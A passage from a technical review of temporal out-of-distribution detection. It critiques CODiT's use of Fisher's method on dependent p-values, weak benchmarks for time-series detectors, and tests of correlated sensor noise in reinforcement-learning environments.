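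The failure of the autoencoders on the frozen camera is what the argument about marginal distributions predicts. As evidence for that argument, however, it depends on whether the autoencoders worked at all. A control is available, because Kaur and colleagues also ran every detector on the same 27 drives with fog, snow or darkness added, which anyone can see in a single frame. The AUROC values were:

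| Shift | Plain autoencoder | β-VAE | Optical flow | CODiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 52.02 | 41.02 | 86.09 | 99.66 |
| Snow | 53.23 | 97.52 | 95.91 | 96.67 |
| Night | 50.86 | 95.57 | 75.07 | 98.94 |

The plain autoencoder performs close to chance in every row. It caught 2.3% of the foggy windows, 1.78% of the night windows and none of the snowy ones. Because it missed nearly all the night windows, we can't conclude anything about frozen cameras from its failure to detect one. The poor results may come from the training or settings of the version in this comparison rather than from the method itself, since Cai and Koutsoukos reported very few false alarms and short delays in their own simulations.

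The β-VAE's results are much better evidence. It scored above 95 on snow and night, and it beat CODiT on snow. It failed on fog, where it rated foggy frames as more normal than clear ones. But it clearly responds to the appearance of frames in this simulator, and it still did poorly on the freeze.

The exact size of that failure is uncertain because the dataset contains only 27 freezes, and so only 27 frozen pictures, however many windows Kaur and colleagues cut from them. The rank of a picture drawn at random from normal data is uniform between 0 and 1, with variance 1/12, so the average over 27 pictures has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{12\cdot 27}$, or about 0.056. A per-frame detector that cannot detect the freeze at all could therefore score anywhere from 0.39 to 0.61 by chance.

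The table also shows that a sequence-aware detector can perform poorly. On night driving, optical flow caught 0.4% of the abnormal windows and took 85 windows on average to raise its first alarm, while the β-VAE, which looks at one frame at a time, took about four.

CODiT's high scores in the table make its result on the drifting cars harder to interpret. Fog is not a temporal shift, yet CODiT detects it almost perfectly, presumably because the network is bad at recognising transformations in unfamiliar kinds of pictures. So CODiT may flag a drifting car because of its motion, or because of something visible in each frame, such as tyre smoke, a car at an odd angle to the road, or a different location. Running a per-datapoint detector on the same clips would have helped to separate these explanations, but Kaur and colleagues compared CODiT only with optical flow there.

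In the frozen-camera test, the individual frames are certainly normal, but the shift is about as crude as a temporal shift can be. The drifting cars are a more realistic problem, but no measurement supports the claim that their individual frames look normal. It rests only on the argument about what a drift is.

### Why CODiT notices a freeze

Shuffling a frozen window changes nothing, which is why the frozen camera fails the shuffling test in the paper's own definition of temporal OOD. The same quirk explains why CODiT works here. None of the five transformations has any effect on a frozen window, so the network receives the same input every time and cannot know which one CODiT applied. Suppose it responds with probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_5$. Its average score over the five equally likely transformations is

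$$-\frac15\sum_{i=1}^{5}\ln q_i \;\ge\; \ln 5 \approx 1.61,$$

whatever the probabilities are. No amount of training can bring it lower. If the network usually recognises transformations of normal driving, with scores near zero, a freeze is bound to stand out.

The frozen camera also shows why one p-value isn't enough. Suppose the network is 96% sure that a frozen window is untouched and gives each of the four other options 1%. If CODiT leaves the window alone, the score is 0.04, which looks normal. With any other transformation, it is 4.6. A single draw would miss the freeze one time in five, but the chance that all 20 draws leave the window alone is about 1 in 95 trillion. Kaur and colleagues make the same point more generally, saying that an abnormal window may pass for normal under one transformation but is unlikely to do so under many.

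Subtracting each frame from the next is enough to detect an exact freeze. If the difference is zero everywhere for half a second while the speedometer shows the car moving, the camera has frozen. The speedometer matters mainly in a simulator, where a car waiting on an empty street may produce identical pictures. In a real camera, electronic noise makes successive pictures differ slightly even when nothing moves. None of the four detectors in the comparison is this simple, so the experiment can't show how much CODiT adds over subtraction. Subtraction would miss a loop of several frames or an old recording that an attacker plays back, but the replay dataset contains neither.

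CODiT also misses some shifts, because it needs normal data with a recognisable order. The healthy sensor's readings are independent draws from $N(0,1)$. Shuffling them, reversing them or skipping every second one yields more independent draws, so the network has nothing to learn and does best by giving each option 20%. When the sensor develops its autocorrelation fault, an ideally trained network still gives each option 20%. The score stays at 1.61 and the AUROC is 0.5, even though CODiT reads whole windows in order and a simple estimate of autocorrelation would find the fault.

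### Twenty p-values from one window

CODiT's main appeal over optical flow is its limit on false alarms. Kaur and colleagues state as a theorem that the probability of a false alarm on a normal window is at most the chosen threshold. The proof uses Fisher's method, which requires independent p-values. They argue that CODiT's p-values are independent because it draws each transformation independently and samples a separate set of held-out windows for each p-value.

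But all 20 p-values describe the same window. If a normal window is somewhat unusual, say because the car is taking a sharp bend, it will tend to get low p-values under many transformations. The proof has a gap because the separate draws make the p-values independent only for a given window and a given set of held-out drives, which is weaker than what Fisher's method requires. Even with the held-out drives fixed, the covariance between two of the p-values equals the variance, across normal windows, of a window's average p-value. It is zero only if all normal windows have the same average p-value.

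The extreme case, where all 20 p-values are equal, shows how much this could matter. A single p-value of 0.2 is unremarkable, and 20 copies of it contain no more information, yet Fisher's method combines them into a p-value below 0.01. With a threshold of 0.05, the detector would raise an alarm whenever the shared value fell below 0.248, which would happen in about 25% of normal windows.

Something similar could happen in practice when a car waits at a traffic light. Its camera sees an almost still scene, which the transformations barely change, so the network does badly for the same reason as on a freeze. Suppose the car is standing still in 10% of normal windows, and these windows get the highest scores under every transformation. Each of their p-values is then at most about 0.1, and combining 20 such values gives less than 0.00001. The detector would raise an alarm at every red light,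 so its false-alarm rate would be 10% even if the engineer had set a target of one in a thousand.

Other papers report the same problem with Fisher's method. *Cross-conformal predictors* (2012) used it to combine several p-values for one test object, each computed from a different part of the training data, and found the results badly miscalibrated because the p-values were heavily dependent. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) proves that when many test objects share one set of held-out examples, their p-values are positively correlated and Fisher's test is no longer valid. This result is relevant to CODiT when it runs on a stream, because it reuses the same held-out windows for every new window. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem covers only one window. For a sequence of windows with a fixed held-out set, they expect the average false-alarm rate to match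 the threshold or even exceed it.

The AUROC figures still hold because Fisher's formula only rescales the product of the p-values, which leaves the ranking of windows unchanged. But a threshold of 0.05 may not give a 5% false alarm rate.

### The measured false-alarm rates

Kaur and colleagues measured false alarms and found fewer than the extreme case would suggest. On the real cars, with 14 held-out windows, the false-alarm rate stayed well below the threshold at every setting from 0.05 to 0.5. They attribute this to the small number of held-out windows. With 14, a p-value can only be a multiple of 1/15, so every p-value is rounded up, and the product is larger than Fisher's formula assumes. This rounding hides some of the effect of dependence. Even so, identical p-values would have produced about 13% false alarms at a threshold of 0.05.

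A second, more informative test used every window from 34 held-out clips, about 862 in all, which made the rounding negligible. It was repeated with five random splits of the data, and this time the average false-alarm rate followed the threshold closely. In a similar simulator test with about 2,800 held-out windows, the rate was also close to the threshold, and closer than for either autoencoder detector. On this evidence, the dependence between p-values is mild in practice.

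But these tests combined only five p-values, while the main driving results combined 20 and a test on walking patterns combined 100. Dependence raises the false alarm rate more when more p-values are combined. If the logarithms of any two p-values have a correlation of just 0.1, then by a standard approximation a threshold of 0.05 gives about 7% false alarms with five p-values and about 15% with 20. In a plot of five random splits, 7% could easily be mistaken for 5%.

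The range of thresholds tested also makes the method look better than it is. Dependence between p-values raises the false-alarm rate at small thresholds but lowers it at large ones. At a threshold of 0.5, for example, five identical p-values would trigger an alarm on only 39% of normal windows. A camera that starts a new window with every frame, 30 times a second, needs a threshold far below 0.05, the lowest one tested.

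### Ways to repair the guarantee

Several rules for combining p-values handle dependence better. *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) identifies only two rules, within two broad classes, that use the same cutoff whether the p-values are independent or identical. These are the Simes method and the Cauchy combination. Both turn twenty copies of 0.2 into 0.2, as they should. Unlike these two rules, doubling the arithmetic mean is valid under every kind of dependence, but it gives 0.4 for the same twenty copies and loses some power to detect real faults.

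*Combining exchangeable p-values* (2024) also lists Fisher's method among those that assume independence. The paper is about p-values whose order carries no information, which fits CODiT well. CODiT computes its 20 p-values in the same way from the same window, so they are exchangeable but not independent.

The later versions of CODiT don't use any of these rules within a window, where the problem arises. In the 2023 conference version, Kaur and colleagues again describe the predictions as independent, combine them by Fisher's method and claim bounded false alarms. The 2024 journal version, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Dependent Data for Cyber-physical Systems with Conformal Guarantees*, addresses dependence between windows. It slides CODiT along a recording of any length, computes one Fisher value per window, and merges these values with rules such as the harmonic mean or the Bonferroni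 method. Merging is a sensible way to treat overlapping windows, but these rules are only reliable when the p-values they combine are valid. CODiT still uses Fisher's method within each window, and if the resulting values are too small, the error carries over into the merged result.

Some of the same researchers avoid the usual assumption of independence in *Memory-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Statistical Guarantees* (Yang, Kaur and colleagues, 2024). They explain that camera frames are often correlated, so they combine the p-values of successive frames by their harmonic mean. But their detector would miss a frozen camera because it scores each frame separately by its distance from a set of stored typical images.

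An engineer can also fix the problem without a new combination rule, by treating the product of the 20 p-values as a raw score. She computes the same product for each held-out normal window, using the same reference data, and then calculates a single conformal p-value from these scores. The guarantee then holds however strongly the 20 values depend on one another, as long as the new window and the held-out windows are independent draws from normal driving and the reference data come from other drives.

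This takes more drives, however. With 14 held-out clips, the final p-value can never be lower than 1/15, so a detector with a threshold of 0.05 would never raise an alarm. It takes at least 20 independent normal drives to get below 0.05, and at least 100 to get below 0.01. Fisher's method can produce combined p-values of one in a million or less from 14 clips, but only by assuming that the p-values it combines are independent, and those from a single window are not.

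## Walking patterns and other sensor recordings

Recordings of healthy people take longer to collect than simulated drives, and Kaur and colleagues had only 16 healthy people for their test on gait. The recordings come from a collection that Hausdorff and colleagues published in 2000, which also covers patients with Parkinson's disease, Huntington's disease and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). One recorded feature is stride time, the time between two successive steps of the same foot. Kaur and colleagues count the patients' gait as temporal OOD because, they argue, a single stride time is not enough to tell whether the walker is ill.

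An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose usual stride times vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds. A healthy walker's strides vary around that person's usual time with a standard deviation of 0.02 seconds, and a patient's with 0.06. Single stride times then have a standard deviation of 0.102 seconds across all healthy people and 0.117 across all patients, so a stride's distance from the overall mean separates the two groups with an AUROC of only 0.54. The spread of 16 strides by the same walker would separate them almost perfectly.

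But spread doesn't depend on the order of the values in a window, so a detector for this example must see a whole window but can ignore its order. Real patients' strides may also differ in order, but Kaur and colleagues didn't test spread and order separately. They compared CODiT only with a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which used autocorrelation features of each window to draw a boundary around normal examples.

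### Five healthy test subjects

Kaur and colleagues used six healthy people for training, five for computing p-values and five for testing, along with 27 patient records, nine for each disease. CODiT scored windows as in the driving tests, but its transformations were now filters that remove slow or fast fluctuations from some or all of the features. The AUROC values, as percentages, were:

| Patients | CODiT, 16 | CODiT, 18 | CODiT, 20 | SVM, 16 | SVM, 18 | SVM, 20 |
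|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALS | 68.62 | 79.61 | 80.69 | 78.25 | 77.73 | 77.99 |
| Parkinson's | 85.38 | 84.25 | 84.40 | 74.11 | 74.18 | 74.52 |
| Huntington's | 94.17 | 95.42 | 93.74 | 76.97 | 76.64 | 76.68 |
| All | 83.85 | 86.66 | 86.68 | 76.23 | 75.99 | 76.21 |

(The numbers 16, 18 and 20 are window lengths.)

CODiT won every comparison but one, and by 17 points or more on Huntington's disease. The exception is ALS with windows of 16, where the SVM won by almost 10 points. With windows of 18, CODiT's result on ALS rose by 11 points, while the SVM's changed by half a point. Two extra readings can't contain that much new information, so the rise is more likely due to chance in training the network.

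The number of people is a bigger source of uncertainty. Windows from one walker resemble each other, and in the extreme case every window from a person gets the same score. A detector with no skill then has an AUROC of 0.5 with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}}$$

for $m$ healthy people and $n$ patients. For 5 and 9 this comes to 0.17, or 17 points in the table. Using all 27 patients only lowers it to 14 points, because there are still just five healthy people to compare them with. Real windows vary within a person, and both detectors scored the same people, so the comparison between them is somewhat firmer than that. Even so, one unusual volunteer among the five could reverse the smaller differences. The three window lengths don't confirm each other either, since they come from the same recordings. If the patients were also older or slower than the volunteers, a detector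 could have picked that up instead of the disease.

### A whole window as one input

The SVM did respectably because someone chose autocorrelation as its input. In principle, an ordinary OOD detector could avoid that choice by treating the whole window as one input. A window of 16 readings is a list of 16 numbers, and a score computed from the list can depend on any relation between them. However, most ordinary detectors compute their score from a classifier's confidence or internal features, and the classifier may have discarded the relation needed to detect the shift.

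In *TS-OOD*, Gungor, Rios and colleagues (2025) tested how well such detectors transfer to time series. They used 13 datasets from a public archive, including recordings of hand movements, brain activity and road traffic. In each dataset, they trained a classifier on half of the classes and treated the other half as out-of-distribution. They tried three kinds of network and eight existing detection methods, including the confidence score of Hendrycks and Gimpel and the feature distance of Lee and colleagues.

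Most of the detectors did poorly. ReAct and DICE, which work from a network's activations, gave no reliable signal. The LSTM, a network that reads a series one step at a time and keeps a running memory, was clearly worse than the other two architectures. Deep feature modelling gave the best results. One version compresses the classifier's features separately for each known class and then reconstructs them. Its score is again the reconstruction error, but computed on features instead of raw readings.

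Detector performance also depended on the classifier. Across the datasets, the correlation between the classifier's accuracy on known classes and the detector's AUROC was 0.885 for deep feature modelling and 0.491 for confidence. With 13 datasets, a correlation below about 0.55 could easily be due to chance. A detector that relies on a classifier's features needs the classifier to have learned good ones, but training doesn't push a classifier to learn more than its task requires. If average acceleration is enough to tell walking from sitting, the features may contain nothing about the order of the strides.

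Some training methods deliberately change the order of a series. Gungor and colleagues also trained networks by contrastive learning, in which the network learns to give similar features to altered copies of one series. One of their seven alterations cuts the series into pieces and rearranges them, and another reverses it. A network that has learned to treat a series and its rearranged copy as the same is poorly suited to detecting an abnormal order. Yet on a selection of datasets, rearranging gave the second-best average AUROC, 0.619, behind 0.634 for an alteration that smoothly stretches the values. The order of the pieces probably didn't matter much for telling those classes apart, and both averages are not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

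### The seasonal ratio score

Several groups have designed detectors specifically for series. An early one is the seasonal ratio score, which Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Time-Series Domain*, built on a standard statistical method for splitting a series into a recurring pattern and a remainder. For each class $y$ of normal series, they extract one typical pattern $S_y$, such as the shape of a heartbeat. Subtracting it from a series $x$ leaves the remainder $r = x - S_y$. Two variational autoencoders, which also take the class as an input, then estimate how probable the series and the remainder are, and the score is

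$$\frac{p(x \mid y)}{p(r \mid y)},$$

where $y$ is the class that the classifier assigns to the new series. The detector raises an alarm when the ratio is too far from its normal average in either direction. Belkhouja and colleagues reason that an OOD series doesn't contain the pattern of any known class, so its ratio will differ from 1.

This reasoning is flawed because subtracting the fixed pattern $S_y$ shifts every series of the class by the same amount, which leaves each series's probability density unchanged. If both autoencoders estimated their densities perfectly, the ratio would be exactly 1 for every series, normal or not. The score can therefore only measure the difference between two imperfect estimates. That difference may still be useful, because networks trained on nearly the same data tend to give similar estimates close to that data and different ones far from it, but subtracting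 the pattern then contributes much less than the paper suggests.

On six main datasets, the best version of the score beat all the other methods in about 70% of comparisons. But likelihood regret, a general method that measures how much an autoencoder's fit to one input improves after extra training on that input, did much better in some cases. With heart recordings of people standing, walking and jumping as the normal data and recordings of atrial fibrillation as the OOD data, the score's AUROC was 0.67 and likelihood regret's was 0.97. With pen-drawn digits as the normal data, the score's AUROC was about 0.7 against each of three related datasets, and likelihood regret's was 1.00.

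Belkhouja and colleagues also tried a detector from the related field of time-series anomaly detection. It often scored exactly 0.50, and they concluded that anomaly detection methods don't suit this task. But they had lowered its learning rate from 0.001 to 0.000001 to keep training stable and trained it for only 500 iterations, so it may hardly have learned anything.

### A second view in frequencies

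A more recent method gives the network the order in a form that is easier to use. Any series can be written as a sum of waves, from slow to fast, and the strength of each wave reflects the series' autocorrelation. The sensor with the autocorrelation fault makes this concrete. A healthy sensor has equal power at every frequency. For the faulty one, the power at frequency $\omega$, relative to the healthy sensor, is

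$$\frac{1-\phi^2}{1-2\phi\cos\omega+\phi^2}.$$

At $\phi = 0.95$, the slowest waves are 39 times as strong as on the healthy sensor, and the fastest are 1/39 as strong. A fault that can't be detected from single readings therefore shows up as a clear change in the strength of these waves, provided the window is long enough to estimate it.

Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026), in *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train one network on the series itself and another on the logarithm of its wave strengths. (Wave strengths alone aren't enough, because a series played backwards has exactly the same ones.) Each network turns a series into a vector $z$ of length 1, which is a point on a high-dimensional sphere. Each known class $c$ has a direction $\mu_c$ on that sphere, and training raises the probability of the right class,

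$$P(c \mid z) = \frac{\exp(\kappa\,\mu_c^\top z)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(\kappa\,\mu_{c'}^\top z)},$$

where $\kappa$ sets how tightly a class clusters around its direction. An extra term in the training objective pulls the two vectors for the same series towards each other. After training, the detector joins the two vectors and scores a new series with a variant of the distance that Lee and colleagues used.

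The test covered 158 datasets from two public archives, one of single-channel series and one of multichannel series. Each dataset served in turn as the normal data, with the others as OOD data. Some of the datasets are outlines of leaves or light spectra of coffee rather than recordings over time. When the normal and OOD data came from the same type of source, such as two kinds of human movement, the new method had an average AUROC of 97.76% on multichannel series, against 93.44% for the best competing method. On single-channel series its lead was negligible, 93.94% to 93.83%.

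In the same results, an ordinary classifier's confidence had an AUROC of 54.45% on the single-channel series, while the distance between its features had 91.90%. So the features contained information about the shift that the confidence score didn't reflect. This agrees with what Gungor and colleagues found using a different kind of test.

The contribution of the frequency view is less clear. Lunardi and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time on the multichannel archive. When the detector accepted 95% of normal series, it missed 5.87% of OOD series from similar sources before they added the frequency view, and the full method missed 6.19%. On OOD series from different sources, the miss rate fell from 3.57% to 2.96%, but the AUROC also fell slightly. The frequency view helped more clearly when the detector used a weaker score, the distance to the nearest training example.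 Most of the improvement came from parts added earlier, the spherical features and a learned mixing of the channels at each time step.

### Padding, stretching and copied channels

Gungor and colleagues criticize tests that take OOD data from other datasets, because brain recordings differ from heart recordings in so many ways that almost any detector can separate them. Lunardi and colleagues object to the alternative, splitting one dataset in two, because both halves come from the same sensors under the same conditions, whereas the changes a deployed system encounters usually involve different sensors or conditions. Both objections are reasonable, but cross-dataset tests are also a problem for temporal OOD detection in particular, because series from different datasets don't fit the same network.

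Belkhouja and colleagues fill missing channels and time steps with zeros. Their racket-sports recordings have six channels and their sign-language gestures have two. When racket sports are the normal data, each gesture therefore has four channels that are zero throughout, and a per-datapoint detector could flag it from the first reading.

Lunardi and colleagues lengthen short series by drawing straight lines between the readings, and fill missing channels with copies of existing ones. In the multichannel archive, a pen-drawn digit has 8 readings in each of two channels, and a measurement of ethanol concentration has 1,751 in each of three. When the digit serves as OOD data for ethanol, it becomes seven straight lines of about 250 readings each, with a third channel identical to the first. The straight lines are an obvious property of the sequence, but the identical channels are visible at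 any single moment. An AUROC near 100% on such a pair of datasets is therefore no evidence that a detector can find an abnormal order in otherwise normal readings.

### Forecasts and conformal alarms

All of these detectors need a trained classifier, and many factories have neither labels nor enough data to train one. Forecasting models pretrained on large collections of time series can now predict a new signal from its recent readings without further training. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) combines three such models with conformal p-values.

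Each model sees the last 52 readings and forecasts the next 15. By the time a reading arrives, there are 15 forecasts of it, made between 1 and 15 steps earlier. The detector takes the absolute error $s$ of each forecast and compares it with past errors $s_1,\dots,s_n$ at the same distance, giving each past error a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1+\sum_{i:\,s_i\ge s} w_i}{1+\sum_i w_i}.$$

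With all weights equal to 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. The detector adjusts the weights as it runs so that recent p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and in a periodic signal it tends to put more weight on errors from the same part of the cycle. The final score is the median of the 15 p-values, which is a much safer way to combine dependent values than Fisher's method. The median falls below a threshold $\alpha$ only if at least 8 of the 15 p-values do. If each p-value is valid, at most $15\alpha$ of them fall below $\alpha$ on average, so the false-alarm rate can't exceed $15\alpha/8$ however strongly they depend on one another.

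The harder problem is whether each p-value is valid, since the errors follow one another in time. The paper uses a known bound for data that are not exchangeable:

$$P(\text{false alarm}) \;\le\; \alpha + \sum_i \frac{w_i}{1+\sum_j w_j}\; d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\mathbf{s},\mathbf{s}^i).$$

Here $\mathbf{s}$ is the whole sequence of errors, including the newest, and $\mathbf{s}^i$ is the same sequence after the newest error and the $i$-th have changed places. The total variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two versions give to any event. If the errors are exchangeable, swapping two of them makes no difference and the extra term is zero. Dependence makes it grow quickly. Suppose the signed errors follow the faulty sensor's formula with $\phi = 0.95$. Moving one of them to a distant place nearly always creates a jump that the original sequence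 would hardly ever contain, and with 99 equally weighted past errors the extra term comes out above 0.5. A detector with a threshold of 1% then has a guarantee of, at best, fewer than about 50% false alarms. (This calculation is for signed errors. Taking absolute values hides some of the jumps and shrinks the term, but it stays far above 1%.)

The bound describes the worst case. If the errors keep the same distribution over time and the detector has enough of them to compare with, the long-run false-alarm rate stays near the threshold, though the alarms bunch together. The bound also assumes the weights are fixed in advance, but the detector learns them from the same stream, so it is uncertain whether the bound applies in practice.

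Dependence also affects detection. A pretrained model learns from the readings it is given, so when the sensor develops its autocorrelation fault, a good model soon starts to use the previous reading in its forecasts. The standard deviation of its errors falls from 1 to 0.31 one step ahead, and to 0.75 at eight steps. Because the detector looks for large errors, it would rate the faulty sensor as more normal than before. Martinez Gil and colleagues note that unusually small errors can be handled in the same way as large ones, which would fix this case if the alarm came quickly enough. Their detector soon adapts to a new pattern of errors. They recommend this because it limits the number of alarms, but it also means that the detector comes to treat a lasting fault as normal.

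### Easy anomalies and generous scores

Martinez Gil and colleagues tested their detector on seven collections of single-channel series, including data from Yahoo, Numenta and NASA's Mars mission. Wu and Keogh (2020) criticised older versions of such collections in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*. They argued that most individual series in the popular datasets have at least one of four flaws, and that much of the apparent progress in the field may be an illusion. The most relevant flaw here, as *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) summarises it, is that many anomalies are so obvious that a simple rule or one line of code finds them.

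If the rule "raise an alarm when the reading is above 100" finds the anomalies in a series, a high score on that series doesn't show whether a detector uses the sequence. But some trivial rules do use it. "Raise an alarm when two successive readings are identical" is one line of code, and it catches a frozen sensor. Wu and Keogh's objection is therefore a stronger argument against complicated detectors than against those that use the sequence.

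They also offered a replacement, the UCR Time Series Anomaly Archive. Its anomalies are synthetic but realistic, and it contains only single-channel series, so it can't test for faults in the relation between sensors. Liu and Paparrizos published another fix in 2024, a curated selection from many existing collections. Martinez Gil and colleagues used this selection, which addresses part of the criticism. They also report that older methods based on distance or density often beat more complex models on recent benchmarks.

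Even with better data, a lenient measure can make a detector look better than it is. With one of the three forecasting models, the new detector had a "point-adjusted" F1 score of 0.925 out of 1. F1 combines the share of abnormal readings that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and point adjustment counts a whole abnormal stretch as found if the detector flags any reading in it. If 5% of readings are abnormal and come in stretches of 200, a detector that raises alarms at random on 1% of readings will hit 87% of the stretches. Its F1 score is about 0.02 before the adjustment and 0.84 after it. Martinez Gil and colleagues also used the correct labels to choose the best threshold for each method. The same detector scored 0.344 on the area under the precision-recall curve, a stricter measure that uses neither point adjustment nor a chosen threshold. The best older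 method in the comparison scored 0.125, so the improvement looks real even if 0.925 greatly overstates it.

None of these measures isolates how much the detector relies on the order of the readings. An easy control would be to shuffle the readings inside every window, normal and abnormal alike, then retrain and retest the detector. If its AUROC hardly falls, the detector was relying on something other than the order.

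## Correlated sensor noise in reinforcement learning

In recorded data, the order of the readings seldom changes without something else changing too. In a simulator, an experimenter can keep the size of the sensor noise fixed and change only how each error depends on earlier ones. Nasvytis and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning (RL) agents. An RL agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward. Over many attempts, it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions that earn a high total reward.

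The motivating example is a robot with a smudge on its camera lens. The smudge distorts every picture in a similar way, so the errors persist from one moment to the next. Most earlier tests used independent noise at each step. Persistent errors can do more harm than errors that cancel out, because the robot keeps correcting in the same wrong direction.

### Earlier tests and PEDM

The main forerunner of these experiments is a set of benchmarks in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021). The benchmarks use seven simulated machines, including a cart that balances a pole (Cartpole) and a two-legged walker. A trained agent runs each machine normally until one of eight faults begins at a random moment. Four affect the sensors: independent noise, readings stuck at zero, readings multiplied by a constant, and noise that slowly grows. The other four change the physics, for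 example by adding wind or altering gravity. Danesh and Fern avoided faults that soon make the agent fall or crash, because those are trivial to detect.

Their own detector forecasts observations 1, 10 or 20 steps ahead, measures the forecast error, and passes it to a CUSUM alarm. The longer forecasts did better on the slowly growing noise, as the researchers had expected.

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, went back to forecasts of a single step. Their detector, PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model), consists of five neural networks that learn how the machine normally responds to the agent's actions. Given the current state and action, each network predicts a bell curve for every number in the next state. PEDM draws 200 guesses from each network and scores the step by the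 error of the best guess:

$$z_t = \min_{b,\,k}\;\frac{1}{d}\,\big\lVert s_{t+1}-\hat s_{t+1}^{\,(b,k)}\big\rVert^2,$$

where $s_{t+1}$ is the actual next state, $d$ is how many numbers it contains, and $\hat s_{t+1}^{\,(b,k)}$ is guess $k$ from network $b$. One good guess among the 1,000 is enough for the step to pass as normal.

This works well when a fault changes what happens in a single step. On severe faults, such as a strong force on a robot arm, the average AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.96 on four machines. On the independent noise of Danesh and Fern it was 0.99 or 1.00 everywhere. That noise is absent before the fault and present after it, so the marginal distribution changes and even a per-datapoint detector has a signal it can use. The slowly growing noise was harder to detect, and PEDM's AUROC fell to 0.57 on Cartpole and 0.63 on the walker. Haider and colleagues left faults that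 show only over longer periods to future work.

### Changing only the correlation

Nasvytis and colleagues made the noise part of normal life. They trained each agent with independent noise already present, then let the noise become correlated at a random moment in each episode, meaning one run of the task. In the "one-step" version each noise value depends on the previous value, and in the "two-step" version it depends on the value two steps back. They built three environments:

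- ARTS (autoregressive time series) has no machine. The agent observes one number per step, which is pure noise, and its actions have no effect.
- ARNO (autoregressive noised observation) adds noise to what the agent sees, after the machine has moved.
- ARNS (autoregressive noised state) adds noise to the machine's actual state before each move, so it disturbs the physics.

ARNO and ARNS use three strengths of noise. When the noise is uncorrelated, light noise lowers the agent's total reward by about 1%, medium noise by 25% and strong noise by 50%.

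Only ARTS guarantees that single observations keep their distribution. In ARNO, an agent that sees the pole further left than it is for many steps in a row will push the cart steadily to one side, and the cart may reach positions it rarely would if the errors canceled. The effect is more direct in ARNS. If a state carried every disturbance forward, ten independent disturbances of variance 1 would add up to a variance of 10, while ten with the same variance and a one-step correlation of $\phi = 0.95$ would add up to 85. A per-datapoint detector might detect this increase, but Nasvytis and colleagues didn't include one in the comparison.

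Even on ARTS, the guarantee depends on how the noise generator works. The printed formula is $Y_t = \phi_1 Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$, without the square root that kept the variance constant for the faulty sensor with $N(0,1)$ readings. At $\phi_1 = 0.95$, the value Nasvytis and colleagues use in their illustrations, the variance would rise to about ten times that of the independent noise. They state that the magnitude stays the same, but in their appendix they say only that the noise comes from statsmodels, a Python library. Its generator's scale setting controls the size of the fresh noise $\varepsilon_t$, not that of the finished series, so the variance would rise unless they rescaled the noise.

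The results suggest that the variance did not rise much. PEDM was trained on independent noise, so if the variance had grown tenfold, many readings would have fallen outside the range of its predictions. By a rough calculation, its AUROC on ARTS would have been about 0.77. Its actual AUROC was 0.51 on one-step noise and 0.50 on two-step noise.

### DEXTER

Nasvytis and colleagues designed DEXTER to detect correlated noise using the last ten observations. For each sensor separately, a software library computes hundreds of statistics from those ten values (794, according to Aljaafari and colleagues), including the minimum, the median, autocorrelations at several time lags and the strengths of different frequencies. Using so many statistics is meant to ensure that an unforeseen fault will disturb at least some of them.

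An isolation forest then scores the statistics. Its many random trees each keep splitting the training windows at a random value of some statistic. An unusual window tends to end up alone after few splits, so a short path through the trees means a high anomaly score. DEXTER averages the scores over all sensors.

A second version, DEXTER+C, passes these scores to a CUSUM alarm. Nasvytis and colleagues set the threshold so that about 1% of fault-free episodes should trigger an alarm. But at each step their rule subtracts only the average normal score. The CUSUM rules of Danesh and Fern and of Mittag and colleagues subtract a little more, which pulls the total back towards zero while the machine is healthy. Without that extra, the total wanders, and a threshold that suits an episode of 200 steps will not suit a longer run. If the healthy total behaves like a random walk, about 80% of fault-free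 runs of 2,000 steps would set off an alarm. (The printed calibration also leaves out the reset at zero, which by the same approximation raises false alarms in a 200-step episode from 1% to about 2%.)

These are the AUROC values for ARTS and ARNO. Acrobot is a two-part pendulum that has to swing itself up, and Reacher is a robot arm.

| Noise | PEDM, one-step | DEXTER, one-step | PEDM, two-step | DEXTER, two-step |
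|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTS | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Cartpole, light | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Cartpole, medium | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Cartpole, strong | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Acrobot, light | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Acrobot, medium | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| Acrobot, strong | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| Reacher, light | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Reacher, medium | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
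| Reacher, strong | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

On ARTS, DEXTER+C took 19.8 steps on average to raise an alarm for one-step noise and 28 for two-step noise. PEDM with the same kind of CUSUM raised no alarm within 200 steps. DEXTER+C is still much slower than optimal. At $\phi = 0.95$, a likelihood-ratio test tuned to the noise and with a similar false-alarm rate would need eight or nine steps for either kind.

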